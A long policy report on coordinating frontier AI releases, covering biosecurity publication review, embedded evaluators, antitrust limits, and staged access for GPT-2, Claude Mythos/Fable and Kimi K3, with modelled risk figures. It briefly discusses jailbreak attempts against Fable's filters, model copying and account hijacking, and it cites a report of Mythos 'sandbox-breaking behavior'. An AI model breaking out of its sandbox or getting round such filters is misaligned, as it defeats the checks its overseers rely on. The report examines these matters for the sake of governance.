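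In February a meeting called by the World Health Organization in Geneva instead favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Many of the participants were flu specialists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. The US board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers and new information. It now backed full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

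The process worked in that no team or journal acted on its own during the review, and it allowed new evidence to be considered. But the board also reversed its position because the December plan depended on giving the withheld details to researchers with a legitimate need for them, and nobody had a workable system for doing so. Without one, the board had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing useful.

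The review also began only after the experiments were over and the journals' referees had read the papers. The outcome depended on who was asked, since a biosecurity panel and a meeting full of flu specialists gave different answers within two months. The voting rule mattered too. Twelve of 18 voters approved the Fouchier paper, but a rule requiring four-fifths approval would have needed 15 votes and stopped it.

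### What AI developers do together

AI developers share a good deal of testing. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes reported their first joint pre-release test, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under voluntary agreements (FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes the results). In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models, though only on models that were already public. These exercises improve estimates of a model's risk, but the developer still decides whether to release it.

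In Pacing the Frontier, a statement from summer 2026, AI employees ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. The statement doesn't call for a pause. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior figures at Google DeepMind and Meta.

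The signatories disagree about what to do next. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because having a plan is better than panicking. The statement is good evidence that people inside the companies feel trapped by competition, but it doesn't give anyone, inside or outside the companies, a vote on any release.

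Five state legislators who sponsored AI safety laws asked for something closer to a joint decision. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the companies to immediately negotiate a common pacing framework, with outsiders able to verify that each company follows it. They left the terms to the companies, so outsiders would check compliance but have no say in what the companies agree to.

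Under an older and more specific proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the other developers pause related work until they have suitable precautions. This is quick, but it lets one alarming result stop everyone, and a false alarm is almost certain if enough developers run enough tests. Asking for a second, independent test before the others stop would reduce this problem.

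### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The team's job is to check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

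The case for evaluators working inside the company is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since its business is testing models and it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the attack supports its point.

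Anthropic began its arrangement with METR in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data and the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, for example, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

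OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. If they learn something by talking to employees, they can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they may say that it refused.

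At both companies the evaluators inform the decision and the public, but the company decides. The evaluators still have some influence, because a developer that released a model against METR's published advice would have to explain itself to customers, courts and its own staff. That influence is weakest when a release is urgent, since weights can't be recalled if the report comes out a month later. The companies also choose their evaluators, which may make an evaluator that hopes for more work reluctant to raise objections.

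Outsiders would have a real say only if somebody had the power to stop a release. Anthropic endorsed giving the government that power in June 2026, and Amodei modeled it on the Federal Aviation Administration's aircraft inspections, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five main elements, including embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz's reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), supports the idea but doubts that tests and audits will have any real effect until somebody explains what happens when a model fails.

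METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator that several developers trust in this way could collect their written estimates and tell each developer how far its estimate is from the others, without revealing anyone's secrets. This would cover the first three steps of the procedure, but neither company has announced such an arrangement.

### Competition law

The last step, a binding vote, is the most likely to be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a promise to slow down as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research protect it only partly. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, also thinks the law might prevent a coordinated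 pause. An agreement to withhold a particular model from the market would raise the same problem.

Official guidance offers little help on this point. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. They opened a joint inquiry on 23 February 2026, according to the Mercatus Center. In July they were still working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

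The closest existing antitrust guidance is a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about capabilities or release dates. A company can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a planned collaboration.

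Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and needed no waiver to do so.

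In the same week, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any leading developer with a concern and said none had asked for one (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). By October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking specialists whether agreements to slow the rollout of new capabilities needed special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

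Lawyers disagree about how a court would rule. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, who thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and are lawful. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge says competition economists look first at whether an agreement cuts output, whatever its purpose. He thinks the companies would have done better to write common safety protocols and let any delay follow from them.

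European law may be no easier to satisfy. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner exhausts, they agreed not to do better than the law required. That agreement made the public less safe, so the case is an imperfect guide to agreements meant to make the public safer. But it shows that lawful technical cooperation can turn into an unlawful promise to hold back.

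Developers could lawfully avoid much of the risk of a harmful release by sharing evidence and then deciding separately. If the five exchange their estimates and each moves halfway towards the average, the chance that at least one makes the harmful release falls from 57.8% to about 21%, without any agreement to withhold. The majority vote would lower it further, to 1.7%. This second reduction is smaller but brings most of the legal trouble, and the surest way to avoid that trouble is for a government to impose the voting rule.

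### Secrets, and developers outside the agreement

Evidence about a model's dangers can reveal how its developer built it. Before METR's terms became public, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some material private: it could help malicious people, or it is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are fair, but outsiders can't easily tell which one explains a particular redaction.

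Bostrom and colleagues note that consulting people about whether to disclose information can mean partly disclosing it. Everyone who reads the full details of an attack method becomes able to release it. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 4.9% with five readers and 18.2% with 20. A group can limit this risk by showing the details to a few people and giving the rest only their conclusions, though the others then have to take more on trust.

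Developers that stay outside a joint decision weaken it. Two holdouts among five, for example, raise the chance of a harmful release to 29.5%. The second step in Amodei's plan, limits agreed across the industry, covers only companies in democratic countries, so Z.ai and Moonshot would remain free to publish. He leaves China to a third step between governments, and in his November essay he welcomed a hotline that the White House had set up with China for reporting AI incidents. A warning sent over the hotline might make a developer in either country more cautious about its next release, but the hotline doesn't commit anyone to withholding a model.

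## Staged access

No developer can make its rivals wait, but any developer can improve its own decision by opening a model to a few users first and to more later. Before each step, it reviews what has happened and decides whether to go on. The developer can reverse most of these steps while it hosts the model. It can't take back published weights, so staged access leaves that decision until last, when the developer knows most about the model.

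### Several decisions instead of one

As noted earlier, halving the five deciders' judgement errors cuts the chance of a harmful release from 57.8% to 10.9%. Staging can achieve this only if it brings in a good deal of new evidence. Suppose each stage gives a developer one more assessment, as accurate as its first and with an independent error, and the developer averages all its assessments. The error of an average of n assessments has a standard deviation 1/√n times that of a single assessment, so halving it takes four assessments in total. Two would lower the chance of a harmful release to 33.6%, and three to 19.2%.

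How the developer uses the assessments matters as much as how many it makes. In the table, each of the five developers goes by the average of its own assessments so far.

| Each developer's rule | Harmful release made (V = −1) | Good release missed (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Assess once, then decide | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Assess up to four times, and publish as soon as the average is above zero | 66.6% | less than 0.001% |
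| Assess four times, then decide | 10.9% | less than 0.001% |
| Assess up to four times, and stop for good if the average falls below zero | 4.5% | 0.03% |

The second rule is worse than not staging. A developer that starts out too optimistic publishes at once, and one that starts out rightly pessimistic gets three more chances to make a mistake. Staging therefore requires a developer to complete the stages before it publishes, however good the first results look. The last rule is the safest, and it loses few good releases here because the five developers rarely all stop, but a single developer following it would miss 19.7% of good releases.

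The stages also have to use different kinds of evidence. If half of the variance in a developer's errors comes from a blind spot shared by all its assessments, four assessments lower the chance of a harmful release only to 41.9%.

Staging also reduces the benefit lost by waiting. In an earlier example, waiting six months for test results lost a quarter of a good release's benefit. If hosted access supplies half of the benefit during the tests and does no harm, waiting loses only an eighth. If a bad release would do as much harm as a good one would do good, waiting is then better unless the release already has more than an 89% chance of being good, compared with 80% without hosted access.

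### What a developer has to learn

From its existing hosted users, a developer can learn much of what it needs to know before widening hosted access, such as whether its safeguards stop harmful requests, how many harmless ones they block, and who is trying to get round them. Before publishing the weights, it also needs to know what people could do with the model after removing the safeguards. Hosted use provides much less evidence about that, because the safeguards are still in place and anyone planning an attack has good reason to avoid a service that keeps records. A year of hosted access without serious incidents is therefore only weak evidence that the weights would be safe to publish.

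The developer also has to decide which attackers to worry about. Zhang proposes describing them by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A test in which novices use a model for an afternoon is weak evidence of what a well-funded laboratory could do with it in a year.

More stages may not settle every question about a model's dangers. Zhang reports that in February 2026, despite extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, which was already public, would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that ruling out the next level of danger might soon be difficult or impossible.

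Stages have no standard length. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research into a model's effects on society generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four steps during 2019. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. Anyone could download each version once it was out. OpenAI also chose four research groups to study the full model before it was public.

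The groups studied different questions, according to OpenAI. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tried to detect text from fine-tuned versions. In August OpenAI still planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan.

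In November OpenAI reported that people in Cornell's survey rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. The small difference between the full model and the 774-million version made OpenAI more willing to publish. Middlebury's researchers, however, had fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

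Each of these steps was irreversible because OpenAI published the model's weights every time. Starting with smaller models limited how much harm an early mistake could do. This works when a smaller model is a good guide to the next one, as it was for the credibility of generated text, but not when a dangerous ability appears only in the largest model.

OpenAI also never had to stop at any point. Although other developers had released larger models since August, OpenAI kept to its plan, partly to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The case shows that stages can produce useful evidence, but it can't show whether a developer would hold back if the evidence were bad.

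### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic staged access to a single model instead of publishing smaller versions first. According to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), Amodei said the company had planned to release Mythos in February but delayed broad access for four months to strengthen its safeguards. On 7 April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Willison quotes the company as saying that the software industry needed time to prepare and that similar abilities would soon spread to less careful developers.

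Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, but the general public did not. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

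On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It chose them because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

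Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking flaws, reporting them to the software's maintainers, and fixing them, rather than finding them. Some of the partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), but Anthropic has not said how severe they were or how many have been fixed. The first stage clearly gave these organisations a lot of information, but it is much harder to tell how much safer it made them.

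### One model, two sets of safeguards

The next stage began on 9 June, when Anthropic released one model under two names, as Claude Fable 5 to the general public and as Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic says the two differ in their safeguards. If Fable's filters detect a request about hacking or most biology and chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the hacking filters for Mythos users and planned to lift the biology and chemistry filters for a few selected researchers.

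Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would get past the filters on any request, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic thought that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and difficult enough that it could catch attackers before they did much damage. That is a reasonable plan for a hosted model but would not work for published weights.

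On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general access. A week later it called Fable 5's safeguards robust enough for general release. The last tests may have finished in between, but Anthropic both set the condition for general release and judged whether it had met it.

Anthropic has relaxed Fable's filters twice since the government suspended both models in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the filters in Fable 5.1, released in September, would step in 85% less often on medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60% less often on cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 60% fewer cybersecurity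 blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as those in 5.1.

If so, the filters have become more precise, which is the kind of learning that staging should produce. Fewer blocks could also mean that more harmful requests get through, and outsiders have little data to tell which has happened. But a host that relaxes its filters too far can tighten them again the same day.

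Organisations can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Anthropic has so far not published the weights of any of these models, a step it could not undo.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, according to the preprint *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). For those eleven days it withheld only the weights, and it did not limit early access to chosen defenders. Commey mentions no test that the model had to pass before Moonshot published the weights.

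A company can find faults in its software in eleven days, but it is unlikely to learn much about how attackers might use a model in that time. If the publication date is fixed in advance, the hosted stage is more a preview than a safeguard. Commey points out that most individuals and small organisations would be unable to use the weights in practice, because Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 specialised chips working together. A state or a rich criminal group could still afford them.

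### Who has to wait

The time gained from a restricted stage is valuable only if the stage delays attackers more than it delays defenders. Commey models this mathematically with three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminals, opportunistic attackers with few resources, and a large, scattered population of defenders. While a developer restricts its AI model, adversaries and defenders look for substitutes, which they may get by theft, by copying or from another developer.

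Each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate, λ per year, so the chance that it has one after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

Commey's main example assumes that adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year of restriction, adversaries have a 61.3% chance of having a substitute and defenders a 50.3% chance. Immediate release would have raised both to 100%, a gain of 38.7 points for adversaries and 49.7 for defenders. Whenever adversaries find substitutes faster, restriction delays defenders more and so gives adversaries a relative advantage in access.

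Release can still be worse. Opportunistic attackers have hardly any substitutes, so they gain nearly the full capability from a release. The capability may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries, so release increases their power slightly more than the defenders'. Published weights also stay public, so any lasting harm from them counts against release, however quickly adversaries find substitutes.

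Commey compares four policies. The scores below combine benefits and harms in arbitrary units, and higher is better. The last column gives the share of 2,048 input combinations in which each policy did best.

| Policy | Score in the main example | Best policy in |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access: hosted or approved users only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defenders first: chosen defenders, then public weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
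| Public weights with safeguards at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Public weights with minimal restrictions at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Even removable safeguards help in this model because they deter casual attackers, though they also hinder some honest work. Controlled access does best when opportunistic misuse would be severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes. With less misuse, the defenders-first policy does best, and with less still, immediate release with safeguards does.

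Commey's results don't settle whether anyone should publish a particular AI model, because he chose the rates, the AI model's usefulness to each side, the amount of misuse and the harm from irreversibility as illustrations and did not estimate them from data. The percentages depend on the ranges he chose for these inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them. Commey's model is more useful for showing what a developer would need to measure before claiming that a delay protects people.

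### The defenders' window

Under the defenders-first policy, early access helps only if the chosen defenders have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Let defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ per year, and let the window last τ years. Commey's Proposition 5 gives their chance of success as

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is now the adversaries' rate. The fraction is the chance that defenders are faster than adversaries, and the bracket is the chance that at least one of the two finishes before the window closes. With μ = 2, λ = 0.95 and a window of six months, the formula gives

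2/2.95 × (1 − e^(−1.475)) = 0.678 × 0.771 = 52.3%

so defenders come first within the window about 52% of the time. Adversaries come first 24.8% of the time, and in the remaining 22.9% neither has finished when the window closes. All three inputs are assumptions. Commey's own example has a deployment rate of 2.5, which would raise the figure to 59.6%.

Doubling the window from six months to a year raises the chance of success from 52.3% to 64.2%, whereas doubling the speed of deployment instead raises it to 74.0%. At the original speed, the chance never exceeds 67.8%, however long the window. If defenders deployed at a rate of 0.5 a year and adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 4 a year, a year's head start would succeed only 11% of the time.

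How quickly flaws are fixed matters more than how many Anthropic's partners find. Finding a flaw protects no one until it is fixed, and publishing the fix can show attackers where to look. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. Estimating μ for Project Glasswing would require knowing how quickly the partners install their fixes, which Anthropic has not published.

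The adversaries' rate is also uncertain. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. According to Commey, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months. Commey warns that this lag is not the time an adversary needs. But if adversaries needed six months on average, the 52.3% would fall to 43.2%.

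### Theft and copying

Every stage before publication depends on the developer keeping control of the weights. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. The leak only made them public earlier than Stability AI had planned, but a developer that had not yet decided whether to publish would have lost the chance to choose.

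The Fable and Mythos pairs share this weakness. Each pair is one model, so anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos's, without the separate filters that make Fable safer.

Attackers can also target the partners who get early access. Suppose each partner has a 0.5% chance of letting an attacker into its account during a stage. The chance that at least one does is 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. The developer can close a hijacked account once it notices, so the damage is smaller than from stolen weights. Still, Commey's formula omits these leaks, which makes the window look somewhat better than it is.

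Copying a model from its answers gets easier as access widens, because each new group of users gives copiers more accounts to hide among. Anthropic uses filters to detect such copying and keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. Amodei doesn't consider copying a serious commercial threat, but he worries more that a copy may have the model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Even a copy that falls short of the original can cause this problem if it reproduces the abilities that help with attacks.

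### When a rival does not wait

Staging improves only the judgement of the developer that does it. If one of the five developers in the running example halves its error through staging and the other four decide after a single assessment, the chance of a harmful release falls only from 57.8% to 51.0%. If four stage and one does not, the chance is 23.3%.

A rival's release also changes what a cautious developer has to weigh. Commey finds that once adversaries have an equally capable model, restriction is worthwhile only if the opportunistic misuse and lasting harm it prevents outweigh what defenders and other users lose. He recommends that developers reconsider when someone abroad publishes new weights, when running a model becomes much cheaper, or when defenders fail to install promised fixes. A rival's release is a reason to reassess marginal risk, but the developer may still have more to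 learn about its own model.

### Defenders left outside

Project Glasswing included about 200 organisations in June, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Protecting the largest suppliers first makes sense, because a fix in widely used software protects everyone who installs it. But a hospital's old or custom-made systems may have flaws that no partner will look for.

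Filters can block defenders as well, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July break-in. After commercial models blocked its requests, it used GLM 5.2 on its own servers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Hugging Face recommended that defenders also keep a vetted model of their own ready for work that hosted models block, but it did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards.

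Commey suggests another remedy, an emergency mode in which a host lifts the filters for identified responders, one case at a time, and reviews the records afterwards. This would be slower than having the weights but much safer than giving them to everybody. Anthropic has widened access differently, by letting business customers use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, even if they have not joined the cybersecurity verification programme.

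### Who chooses the first users

Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners, and several of them had business ties with it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Mythos Preview to participants through their cloud services. They also run a large share of the software that most needs protecting, so any sensible list would probably include them. In borderline cases, though, a company choosing alone can favour its customers over equally deserving outsiders, who may never learn why it excluded them.

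The choice of early users also affects what a stage can reveal. Users who depend on the developer for access may hesitate to report embarrassing results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" or government auditors choose them instead. Testers would then worry less about losing access, and a wider range of users would probably find a wider range of problems. Such a board would need much less power than a release authority, because it would decide who sees a model early, not whether anyone may publish it. It could correct a bad choice by ending that user's access.

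A government may be less neutral than the proposal assumes. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept their access to Mythos Preview during the June suspension, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. When Washington first eased the controls, it gave more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions access to Mythos 5 (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026). Countries share the same software flaws, so a list drawn up by one country will leave out people elsewhere whose work helps protect it.

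The developer usually decides how long the stage lasts, regardless of who chooses the users. Revenue from hosted access gives it a reason to keep the weights private for too long, while impatient customers press it to release them too soon. One founder told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because they kept triggering its filters. Commey would tie the end of the defenders' window to conditions outsiders can check, such as tested fixes, protected systems and help for organisations that could not install the fixes themselves.
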